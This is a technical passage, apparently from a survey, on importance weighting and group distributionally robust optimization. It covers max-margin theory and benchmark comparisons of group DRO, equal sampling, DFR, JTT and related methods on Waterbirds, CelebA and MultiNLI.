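For linear classifiers, theory identifies the solution exactly. Let the label $y$ be $1$ or $-1$, and let the classifier predict the sign of $\theta \cdot x$. The margin on example $i$ is $m_i = y_i\,\theta \cdot x_i$, which is positive for a correct prediction, and the logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m_i})$. If some $\theta$ makes every margin positive, the data are linearly separable. Doubling such a $\theta$ changes no prediction but lowers every loss, so the parameters keep growing during training and only their direction can converge. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved that the direction tends to the maximum-margin classifier,

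$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_{\|\theta\| = 1} \ \min_i \ y_i\,\theta \cdot x_i,$$

whose smallest margin is as large as possible.

This formula contains no weights. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains why weighting does not change the limit. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as putting three copies of it in the dataset, and copies do not affect the smallest margin. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) shows formally that, for linear classifiers on separable data, gradient descent reaches the same direction under any fixed positive weights.

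Example $i$ contributes to the gradient in proportion to $w_i/(1 + e^{m_i})$, which is close to $w_i e^{-m_i}$ once the margin is large. At the start, an example with weight 256 has 256 times the influence of one with weight 1. Once its margin is larger by $\log 256$, or about 5.5, the two have equal influence. Both margins then keep growing while the difference stays near 5.5, so the effect of the weights shrinks relative to the margins.

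Suppose there is a negative example at 0 with weight 256 and a positive example at 1 with weight 1. A classifier with slope $s$ and threshold $t$ has margins $st$ and $s(1-t)$. For a given large slope, the weighted loss is lowest at about

$$t = \frac12 + \frac{\log 256}{2s}.$$

The threshold is 0.64 at a slope of 20 and 0.53 at a slope of 100. As the slope grows, the threshold approaches the midpoint, which is also the solution without weights. But the slope grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the margins grow, so the weights can still have a visible effect after long training.

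### Cats, dogs and sentence pairs

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether ordinary networks behave the same way. They trained a convolutional network on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labeled as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, that number was no longer clearly related to the weights.

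The networks also agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, whereas networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. (The two figures are not fully comparable, because each weighted model's label was a majority vote over nine runs, which removes some of the randomness.)

A photograph of a cat has the same correct label whatever its weight, so weights might not be expected to matter when classes don't overlap. To make the classes overlap, Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels in each class. The network could still fit every training label, and the weights still had no meaningful effect at the end of training.

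The same pattern appeared with BERT, a pretrained language model, when it was trained to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, the share of sentence pairs given each label took more than 100 passes over the training data to stabilize. Practitioners usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, so they may stop while the weights still have an effect.

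An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared size of the parameters to the loss, restored some of the weights' influence, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. This fits the theory, because an L2 penalty keeps the parameters from growing without limit and dropout does not. Batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network, also preserved some of the effect, for reasons Byrd and Lipton could not explain. They were not satisfied with L2 as a remedy, because the effect of a chosen weight then depends on a penalty coefficient that has no obvious connection to that weight.

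### Weights that change during training

DRO updates its weights as the losses change, so results about fixed weights don't automatically apply. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the theory to changing weights. For a linear model with squared loss, each gradient step is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_i q_i^{(t)} \big(\theta^{(t)} \cdot x_i - y_i\big)\, x_i.$$

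The weights $q_i^{(t)}$ change how far the parameters move along each training input $x_i$, but the total movement is always a combination of those inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination, added to the starting point, fits all the data. The parameters therefore converge to the same point under any sequence of weights that brings the training loss to zero.

For example, suppose a linear model starts from zero and trains on the inputs $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, each with target 3. The parameters $(3,3,0)$, $(0,0,3)$ and $(1,1,2)$ all fit both examples, but gradient descent can reach only $(1,1,2)$ because it is the only one that is a combination of the two inputs. Zhai and colleagues confirmed the result on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, where ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

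Their classification theorem shows that training again converges to the maximum-margin classifier, provided the weights converge to positive values. Group DRO can satisfy this condition because its update multiplies each group's weight by the exponential of that group's loss, and this factor approaches 1 as the loss vanishes. The classification theorem does not cover CVaR, which gives zero weight to every example whose loss is below the cutoff, but the regression result still applies if the training loss goes to zero.

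Zhai and colleagues also prove a version of this result for very wide networks trained with squared loss. As the width grows, the reweighted network's predictions get closer to those of ERM. A weak L2 penalty does not prevent this. If the regularized network's training loss falls below $\epsilon$, its predictions are within about a constant times $\sqrt\epsilon$ of those of ordinary ERM. To produce a different model, the penalty has to be strong enough to prevent a near-perfect fit.

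These theorems assume unlimited training time and networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models. Practical networks can change their internal features much more, so the theorems suggest an explanation for their behavior but do not prove it.

### Group DRO with and without regularization

The experiments that made this problem well known for DRO came earlier, in 2019. Sagawa and colleagues trained models on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI.

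| Dataset | Label and related attribute | Training examples | Smallest group | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Kind of bird, background | 4,795 | Waterbirds on land | 56 (1.2%) |
| CelebA | Hair color, gender | 162,770 | Blond men | 1,387 (0.9%) |
| MultiNLI | Relation of two sentences, negation | 206,175 | Entailment with negation | 1,521 (0.7%) |

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, with 95% of each kind of bird on the matching background. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, a pretrained image network, on the two image datasets and BERT on MultiNLI.

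They compared standard training, training with a strong L2 penalty, and early stopping. Standard training used the usual settings and ran for 300 passes through the data on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. For the strong L2 penalty, they raised the usual coefficient from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. Early stopping ended training after one pass on the image datasets and three on MultiNLI. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

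| Training | Dataset | Average: ERM | Average: group DRO | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong L2 | CelebA | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
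| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard training (ERM), every model classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly, even in its worst group. Group DRO therefore had little left to improve on the training set, and its test results on CelebA and MultiNLI were almost the same as ERM's. On Waterbirds, its test result was 17 points better, although both methods had fitted the training set perfectly. The zero-loss argument is consistent with this difference because it doesn't predict which of the perfect solutions training will find.

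Regularization alone lowered worst-group accuracy on the image datasets. A strongly penalized network can't fit everything, and ERM then fits the smallest groups poorly because they count for so little in the average. On Waterbirds with strong L2, worst-group accuracy on the training data was 35.7% with ERM and 97.5% with group DRO, and most of group DRO's accuracy carried over to the test data. The improvement therefore requires both regularization, which forces a trade-off between groups, and DRO, which shifts that trade-off toward the worst group.

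Group DRO's average accuracy stayed close to ERM's. With early stopping, it was 0.6 to 2.8 points lower. With a strong L2 penalty, it was 2.3 points lower on CelebA but 0.9 points higher on Waterbirds. On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues tried L2 coefficients from 0.01 to 10 and found no improvement over training without a penalty, so only early stopping helped there.

Even with strong L2 regularization, the model overfitted small groups more than large ones. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test data in the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point in the largest. This difference motivates adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, which raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%. The same adjustment would not affect ERM, because it would only add a constant to the average loss.

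### Why larger models can do worse

If up-weighting fades because the network fits all its training data, a smaller network might do better. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) by varying model size while giving every group the same total weight. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. The error rose above 60% for wide networks that fitted all the training data, although their average error was lower.

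In one experiment on Waterbirds, the models were logistic regressions on random combinations of features from a pretrained network, trained with extra weight on small groups. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a model that used 90 combinations. Among models with zero training error, the lowest was 42.4%. Without the extra weight, worst-group error was high at every model size.

Their explanation is that gradient descent favors solutions that memorize few examples. Suppose 1,000 training images include 50 with the wrong background and 100 in which the bird is hard to recognize. A model that relies on the background must memorize the 50, whereas one that relies on the bird must memorize the 100. Both can reach zero training error, but gradient descent favors the first, which fails on new birds in front of the wrong background. A small model can't memorize the 50 exceptions, so if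 they carry enough weight, relying on the background gives a higher training loss than relying on the bird.

In a linear model, this preference follows from maximizing the margin. The maximum-margin classifier has the same direction as the smallest $\theta$ that gives every example a margin of at least 1. If the inputs contain many random noise features, the model can fit an example using that example's noise without affecting predictions on other examples. Each example memorized this way adds roughly the same amount to the squared size of $\theta$, so the smallest $\theta$ tends to memorize the fewest examples.

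Sagawa and colleagues prove that the worst-group error is then at least two thirds when the majority makes up more than 99.95% of the data and the spurious feature is much less noisy than the real one. Without the noise features, reweighting can bring the error below one quarter. These conditions are extreme, but simulations with a 90% majority showed the same pattern: the best small model had an error of 28.5%, and large models had an error of about 55%.

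The effect depends on the data. When the simulated groups were equally large, or when the spurious feature carried no information, larger models had lower worst-group error. Removing majority examples can therefore help where reweighting does not, because it leaves fewer examples that a model relying on the real feature would have to memorize.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) helps explain why average accuracy can hide the problem. It proves that ERM has a trade-off between a model's reliance on a spurious feature and its ordinary test loss. Using the spurious feature can improve predictions when new data resemble the training data.

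### Losses with polynomial tails

Wang and colleagues argue that the loss function is at fault, and not overparameterization itself. The logistic loss falls exponentially as the margin grows, which lets a fixed difference in margin cancel any weight. They replace it with a loss that falls more slowly. Above some margin $\beta$ it is

$$\ell(m) = \frac{1}{(m - \beta + 1)^{a}}, \qquad a > 0.$$

When the parameters have a large norm $R$ and direction $u$, the weighted loss is close to

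$$\frac{1}{R^{a}} \sum_i \frac{w_i}{(y_i\, u \cdot x_i)^{a}}.$$

Increasing $R$ now scales all the terms equally, so the best direction still depends on the weights. In the example with points at 0 and 1 and weights of 256 and 1, setting $a = 1$ gives a threshold of about 0.94 at any large slope, whereas the logistic threshold returns to 0.5 as the slope grows.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the usual weights may be too weak for this loss. In their setting, one class has $\tau$ times as many training examples as the other, and both are equally common in the test data. The usual weight for the smaller class is $\tau$, but their guarantee requires about $\tau^3$. If $\tau$ is 10, the required weight is about 1,000 instead of 10.

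They tested the loss on 5,000 cats and 500 dogs, and on 2% of CelebA, where the smallest group had 33 images. The test sets were balanced. The table gives average test accuracy in percent. The networks fitted all their training data, except in the last column. The stronger weights are the natural weights raised to the power 1.5 for cats and dogs, and squared for CelebA.

| Data | Loss | No weights | Natural weights | Stronger weights | Stronger weights, early stopping |
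|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Cross-entropy | 79.6 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 85.1 |
| CelebA | Polynomial | 78.5 | 80.7 | 82.7 | 85.9 |
| Cats and dogs | Cross-entropy | 60.5 | 57.8 | 57.4 | 61.2 |
| Cats and dogs | Polynomial | 56.4 | 60.4 | 63.0 | 63.5 |

Cross-entropy is the negative log-probability of the correct label, which for two classes is the logistic loss. Weights did not help cross-entropy when the network fitted all its training data, but they did help the polynomial loss. On CelebA, however, cross-entropy with early stopping did better than the polynomial loss without it. When both used early stopping, the 0.8-point difference between them was not statistically significant.

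On CelebA, again without early stopping, worst-group accuracy was 43.1% for cross-entropy, with or without natural weights, and 53.3% for a tuned polynomial loss. Group DRO, which changes the weights during training, reached 60.4% with cross-entropy and 66.5% with the polynomial loss. Changing the weights therefore had an effect even though the networks fitted all their training data, which is another reason not to assume that practical networks behave as they would in the limit of infinitely long training. Discarding images until the groups were the same size gave 72.1%, with a standard error of 8.6 points.

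### Training that stays above zero loss

Some models never come near zero loss. A language model can't predict the next word with certainty if several words could follow, so improving its predictions on one kind of text may still worsen them on another. Training only a small part of a large network can also leave some loss. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to weight the loss when retraining only a network's last layer, which usually has too few parameters to fit every example. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) attributes the method's gains mainly to better group balance in the retraining data, and rejects an explanation based on the implicit bias of gradient descent.

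*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) studies how networks that can fit all their training data behave before they do so. It notes that the theory of where training ends up is limited, since even for two-layer linear networks, nobody has rigorously shown that gradient descent finds the best maximum-margin solution.

Choosing when to stop training, or how strong a penalty to use, requires validation data from the smallest groups. Without the balancing that Sagawa and colleagues used, the Waterbirds validation set would contain only about 14 waterbirds on land. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared group DRO and other methods without such balancing, on small datasets where the spurious correlation was very strong in both the training and validation data. They found that having too few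 minority examples made the choice of models and training settings unreliable.

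## Do simpler methods match group DRO?

On Waterbirds and CelebA, several simpler methods come within a few percentage points of group DRO's worst-group accuracy, and some have higher published figures. On MultiNLI, giving every group equal weight did not help, whereas group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points. A fair comparison must also account for the group labels each method uses, because many alternatives train without them but need them in the validation data to choose the final model. Two of these methods did worse than ERM on CelebA when the validation data had no group labels.

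### Sampling every group equally

The most direct alternative is to give each example a fixed weight inversely proportional to its group's size, so that all groups have the same total weight. On Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land then counts about 62 times as much as each of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues implemented this by sampling every group with equal probability during training. They tuned this method, ERM and group DRO, then compared all three. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with standard errors that reflect only the size of the test groups.

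| Dataset | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: equal sampling | Worst group: group DRO | Average: ERM | Average: equal sampling | Average: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 ± 1.9 | 88.0 ± 1.3 | 91.4 ± 1.1 | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
| CelebA | 47.8 ± 3.7 | 83.3 ± 2.8 | 88.9 ± 2.3 | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 ± 1.6 | 64.8 ± 1.6 | 77.7 ± 1.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 |

On the two image datasets, equal sampling achieved more than 85% of group DRO's improvement over ERM. The remaining difference is small in absolute terms. The CelebA test set contains 180 blond men, of whom group DRO classified 160 correctly (88.9%) and equal sampling 150 (83.3%). A difference of ten photographs is weak evidence for ranking one method above the other, especially since another training run could give somewhat different results.

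The 13-point difference on MultiNLI is about six times its standard error. Equal sampling gives each group the same weight regardless of how hard it is to fit, whereas group DRO shifts weight away from a group once its loss falls below the others'. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that equal sampling overemphasized the rare group on MultiNLI at the expense of the rest. Equal weighting had the same weakness in the small squared-loss example, where the worst-group loss was 0.45, compared with 0.36 under group DRO.

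Sagawa and colleagues tuned group DRO more than the other methods on the image datasets. For each method, they tried three strengths of L2 penalty and kept the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. For group DRO, they also tried six values of the constant $C$ in the size adjustment $C/\sqrt{n_g}$. They did this at only one penalty strength to limit group DRO's advantage, but it still had eight settings, compared with three for each of the other methods.

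The adjustment may explain the result on Waterbirds. In the previous section's experiments, group DRO without the adjustment reached 84.6% with a strong L2 penalty and 86.0% with early stopping, both below the 88.0% for equal sampling. The stopping point was not tuned in those experiments, so the comparison is not exact. On CelebA, group DRO already reached 88.3% without the adjustment. On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues did not use the adjustment and trained all three methods for three passes over the data, so extra tuning does not explain the largest difference in the table.

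Another way to balance the groups is subsampling, which discards examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. This leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of 162,770 in CelebA, less than 5% in each case. Training becomes much faster, and the network sees fewer majority examples, on which relying on the spurious feature lowers the loss. However, the discarded data could have helped the network learn better features.

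In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2022), Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tested subsampling and reweighting. They concluded that balancing the data in these ways matches more elaborate methods without adding any training settings to tune. They also found that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

### Retraining only the last layer

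Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson introduced in 2022, replaces only the last layer of a network trained with ERM. In an image classifier, the earlier layers turn the image into a list of features, and the last layer combines those features into a prediction. DFR assumes that the ERM network has learned useful features of both the bird and the background, but that its last layer relies too much on the background. It therefore trains a new last layer on a small dataset with equally many examples from each group. Because the features stay fixed, this is ordinary logistic regression.

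DFR needs group labels only for this small dataset, which usually comes from the validation data. On CelebA, that means labeling 19,867 images, whereas group DRO needs labels for the 162,770 training images as well.

Using the validation data this way also lets DFR train on examples that group DRO does not. The standard Waterbirds validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. DFR can train its last layer on all 133, while group DRO uses them only to choose between models. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) lists worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 92.9% for DFR and 89.9% for group DRO, both taken from earlier papers. The difference could be due to the data as much as the method.

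DFR performs worse when it has to draw its balanced dataset from the training data. Jo and colleagues list this version at 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA, against 90.6% and 89.3% for group DRO. A shortage of examples cannot explain the CelebA result, because the training set has 1,387 blond men and the validation set only 182. A more likely reason is that the network has already fitted the training images. Its features may make a memorized image easy to classify correctly, even if they would not help with a new image of the same kind.

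DFR's results also depend on how it is implemented. Balancing the CelebA validation data leaves only 728 images, and the result depends on which images are kept. The original method repeats this selection several times and adds a penalty that favors using few features. Luo and colleagues ran a simplified version with a single selection and no such penalty. It reached 89.7% on Waterbirds but only 62.8% on CelebA, compared with a published 88.3% on CelebA for the full method.

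### Training twice

Just Train Twice (JTT), which Evan Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, trains the network without group labels. It first trains an ordinary model for a limited time and records which training examples that model gets wrong. It then trains a second model with a higher, fixed weight on those examples.

JTT works best when its first model relies heavily on the spurious feature. On Waterbirds, a model that used only the background would misclassify the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land, and get everything else right, so JTT would find these two minority groups without group labels. Multiplying the weight of these 240 images by 20 would raise their share of the total weight from 5% to 51%.

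A real first model's errors are less useful to up-weight. If the model trains for too long, it fits all the training examples and no errors remain. If it stops too early, its errors include many ordinary images that it has not yet learned. Like CVaR and the other forms of DRO that weight individual examples, JTT also up-weights mislabeled examples. The user therefore has to choose how long to train the first model and how much extra weight to give its errors.

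### How much depends on labeled validation data

JTT's published results depend on validation data with group labels to make these choices. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 81.1% with such labels and 40.6% without them. Learning from Failure, another method that identifies examples that are difficult for a biased model, falls from 77.2% to 24.4%. Without the labels, both methods do worse than ordinary training (ERM), which reaches 44.6% on the same dataset.

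Luo and colleagues copied the JTT and Learning from Failure figures from earlier papers. Their table lists the same average accuracy with and without validation labels for each method, 88.0% for JTT and 85.1% for Learning from Failure. Models selected in different ways are unlikely to have the same accuracy to one decimal place, so at least the average figures need checking.

A large decrease is still to be expected, however, because without group labels a model is usually chosen by its average validation accuracy. Blond men make up 182 of the 19,867 validation images in CelebA, so doubling their accuracy from 40% to 80% raises the average by less than 0.4 percentage points. A model that achieves this but loses half a point on everyone else would have a lower average. JTT's average accuracy on CelebA is more than seven points below ERM's, so choosing by average accuracy would favor ERM.

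Like JTT and similar methods, group DRO depends on group-labeled validation data, which Sagawa and colleagues used to choose their models. Without any group labels, neither JTT nor group DRO can be used as it was for its published results.

More recent methods do better without using group labels. MaskTune hides the parts of an image that a trained model relies on most, then continues training to force the model to use other features. Its published worst-group accuracy is 86.4% on Waterbirds and 78.0% on CelebA. Luo and colleagues report 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA for their method, SAGE.

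SAGE sorts the training images into clusters of similar images, which are meant to reflect spurious features such as the background. It then adapts an image generator to produce more images of each cluster. It adds generated images from rare clusters to the training set, and replaces the labeled validation data in DFR with a synthetic set that has equal numbers from each group of similar clusters.

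Most of SAGE's improvement comes from retraining the last layer. On CelebA, adding synthetic training images without this step raised worst-group accuracy from 44.6% to only 49.8%. Using the original training set and retraining the last layer on synthetic images gave 79.5% to 82.6%, depending on the number of images. Instead of group labels, SAGE uses computation and two large pretrained models, one to cluster images and one to generate them. This could be worthwhile for photographs, which such models handle well, but is less certain for specialized images such as medical scans.

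### Benchmark results in 2026

Jo and colleagues compare more methods, including their own, POTER, which weights training examples by their similarity to a set of validation examples that favors minority groups. SSA and GIC use the labeled validation data to guess each training example's group, then run group DRO with the guessed groups. AFR gives more weight to examples with high losses when it retrains the last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

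| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 62.6 | 47.7 | 58.6 |
| JTT | Validation | 83.8 | 81.5 | 69.3 |
| AFR | Validation | 90.4 | 82.0 | 68.7 |
| SSA | Validation | 89.0 | 89.8 | 69.9 |
| GIC | Validation | 86.3 | 89.4 | 72.5 |
| POTER | Validation | 90.9 | 90.4 | 71.0 |
| DFR on training data | Training and validation | 90.2 | 80.7 | 58.0 |
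| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.6 | 89.3 | 69.0 |

Group DRO is within about four points of the best method on each of the three datasets, though it is not the best on any of them. SSA and GIC do as well on CelebA with guessed groups as group DRO does with the true ones. This suggests that labeling the whole training set may be unnecessary when a labeled validation set is available. It does not show that group DRO is unnecessary, since SSA and GIC both use it.

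Differences of one or two points in such tables mean little, because the same method gets different results in different papers. On Waterbirds, group DRO gets 91.4% in the original experiments, 90.6% in Jo and colleagues' table and 89.9% in Luo and colleagues' table. Jo and colleagues also report two accuracies for AFR on the unaltered Waterbirds dataset, 90.4% in this comparison and 88.3% in another, so their figures do not all come from the same runs. Neither 2026 comparison includes MultiNLI, the dataset on which equal sampling fell furthest behind group DRO.

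Wrong labels change the ranking much more. Jo and colleagues randomly flipped some of the training labels but kept the validation labels correct.

| Dataset | Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| Waterbirds | AFR | 88.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 52.9 |
| Waterbirds | POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 89.3 | 66.9 | 59.5 | 54.8 |
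| CelebA | AFR | 80.9 | 69.4 | 67.7 | 58.8 |
| CelebA | POTER | 90.4 | 87.6 | 82.8 | 78.2 |

Even random label errors can fill a small group with the wrong examples. Suppose the Waterbirds groups are based on recorded bird labels, and 10% of those labels are wrong. About 350 of the 3,498 landbirds on land then appear as waterbirds on land, alongside only about 50 correctly labeled waterbirds. About seven in eight images in that group are mislabeled, and group DRO gives the group extra weight because its loss is high. Equal sampling would have the same problem because it gives the group a quarter of the total weight. POTER is less exposed because it weights images individually.

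### A rerun with eight minority examples

Delzer and Bender ran every method in their comparison themselves, applying each to the same nine networks, which had already been trained with ERM on small image datasets with strong spurious correlations. Eight of the networks had 800 training images and 200 validation images, with only eight training images and two validation images in each minority group. In the "two minorities" versions of the datasets, the spurious feature matched the label in 98% of the images, which left one small group in each class. In the "one minority" versions, only one class had a small group.

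The spurious feature in Squares, a set of artificial images, is the brightness of the background. In Smiling, which uses CelebA photographs, it is the opacity of a watermark. In Blond it is gender, and in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, it is the hospital where the image was made. Follicles contains microscope images of ovarian follicles, and its smallest group has 93 training images. The table gives test accuracy in percent for the worst group and for the equally weighted average of the four groups.

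| Dataset | Group average: ERM | Group average: DFR | Group average: group DRO | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: DFR | Worst group: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two minorities | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 |
| Squares, one minority | 68.1 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| Smiling, two minorities | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 |
| Smiling, one minority | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 |
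| Blond, two minorities | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| Blond, one minority | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 |
| Camelyon17, two minorities | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 |
| Camelyon17, one minority | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 |

Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than DFR on seven of the nine datasets, but a higher group average on only five. (In their text, Delzer and Bender list only three datasets on which DFR had the higher group average, which does not match their table.) Averaged over all nine datasets, worst-group accuracy was 22% for ERM, 36% for DFR and 48% for group DRO. Delzer and Bender attribute the difference to group DRO's ability to change every layer and its use of all the training data.

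Group DRO took much longer to train than DFR. DFR usually finished within a few passes over its small dataset, while group DRO often needed several hundred passes and sometimes more than a thousand. Even the longest run took less than two hours because there were so few images, but a similar number of passes over a large dataset would take a lot of compute.

Neither method was tested under its usual conditions. Group DRO normally trains a network from scratch or from general pretrained weights, but here it was applied to a network that had often already fitted the minority examples. Its losses were therefore small from the beginning and left little to correct. DFR had the same problem because its balanced dataset came from the training images. In most cases this dataset had 32 images, and the network already classified all of them correctly.

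Follicles was the exception, with DFR more accurate than group DRO on both measures. The ERM network had initially classified only 81.6% of DFR's 372 images correctly, which left more room for improvement. But the Follicles test set has only about 150 images, so a four-point difference in its worst group may come from a single image. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that taking DFR's data from the training set probably made DFR less effective. Their experiment is therefore a fair test of the methods with a biased network and no additional data, but not of DFR with separate data.

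A third method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, did better than both, with an average worst-group accuracy of 63% over the nine datasets. It changes images until the network's prediction changes, gets the correct labels from a teacher, and adds the images the network misclassified to the training set. It does not use group labels, but in this study its teacher was a model trained on data with groups of equal size, which the other methods did not have. Bender is also one of the method's developers.

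Choosing between models was also difficult because a minority group had only two validation images. One more correct prediction in that group raises its accuracy by 50 points and the average over the four groups by 12.5 points, and a model can gain that much by chance.

Delzer and Bender repeated some of the tests with group labels from an automatic tool, which sorts images by the parts that influence the network's predictions. On Smiling with two minorities, only 20% of the images that the tool assigned to one small group belonged there, and 58% of those it assigned to the other. Yet group DRO's worst-group accuracy was higher with these labels (40.8%) than with the correct ones (4.8%). Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mainly to the tiny size of the validation groups.

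## Does the guarantee reach data unlike the training data?

The worst-case loss bounds the expected loss only for test distributions inside the uncertainty set. Reweighting the training distribution cannot add new kinds of input, so the guarantee does not cover them. Wasserstein sets allow new inputs, but only as limited changes to the training examples. In tests on new hospitals, cameras and image styles, group DRO has generally done no better than ERM.

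### What the bound covers

The bound holds for the exact worst-case loss, but training can only estimate that loss from a sample. A complete guarantee therefore adds a term for the estimation error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

Suppose 95% of the data in use follow some distribution in a KL or chi-square ball, and 5% are of a kind that the training distribution never produces. This mixture has infinite divergence from the training distribution, so no ball of finite radius contains it. If the worst-case loss over the ball is 0.4, the familiar 95% add at most 0.38 to the expected loss, but the bound doesn't limit the loss on the other 5%. If that loss is 10, the expected loss can be as high as 0.88. A larger radius would only shift more weight between the familiar examples.

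Gao and Kleywegt point out that a KL ball around a finite sample contains no continuous distribution. The ball therefore excludes the distribution that produced the training data if the data include a continuous quantity such as blood pressure. Guarantees for reweighting can instead refer to a ball around the true distribution $P$, with the sample used to estimate the worst case in that ball. These guarantees cover unseen examples of the kinds that $P$ produces, in changed proportions. A few f-divergences, such as Burg entropy, allow some probability on unobserved points, but the amount doesn't depend on how extreme those points are.

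Even for distributions inside the set, a low expected loss allows rare severe failures. Suppose losses are never negative, CVaR at 1% is 0.5, and a severe failure has a loss of 10. If failures make up a share $p$ of the data, with $p$ below 1%, the adversary can raise their weight to $100p$. They then contribute $1000p$ to the expected loss, which cannot exceed 0.5, so $p$ is at most 0.05%. That still allows 50,000 failures in 100 million uses. Assigning failures a higher loss would tighten the limit, but training can only respond to failures in its data, and a failure that happens once in 100 million uses will probably not occur in a million training examples.

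### Moving examples instead of reweighting them

A Wasserstein adversary can change the training examples, at a transport cost that depends on how far it moves them. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use this adversary to train neural networks. The cost $c(z, z_0)$ of changing $z_0$ into $z$ is usually the squared distance between their inputs, or infinite if their labels differ. They define the Wasserstein distance $W_c$ from this cost without taking a root, so the radius is in squared units when the cost is a squared distance.

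A fixed radius leads to a very hard problem for deep networks, so they set a price $\gamma$ per unit of cost instead. The penalized problem has the dual form

$$\max_Q \big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q\,\ell(\theta; Z) - \gamma\, W_c(Q, \hat P_n) \big\} = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \phi_\gamma(\theta; z_i),$$

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_i) = \max_z \big\{ \ell(\theta; z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_i) \big\}.$$

The total transport cost is an average over the examples, so the adversary can choose a new point for each one separately. It picks the point with the highest loss after subtracting $\gamma$ times the cost of moving there. Every example keeps its weight of $1/n$. For a fixed radius $\rho$, the worst-case loss is the minimum, over all $\gamma \ge 0$, of $\gamma\rho$ plus the average of these penalized losses.

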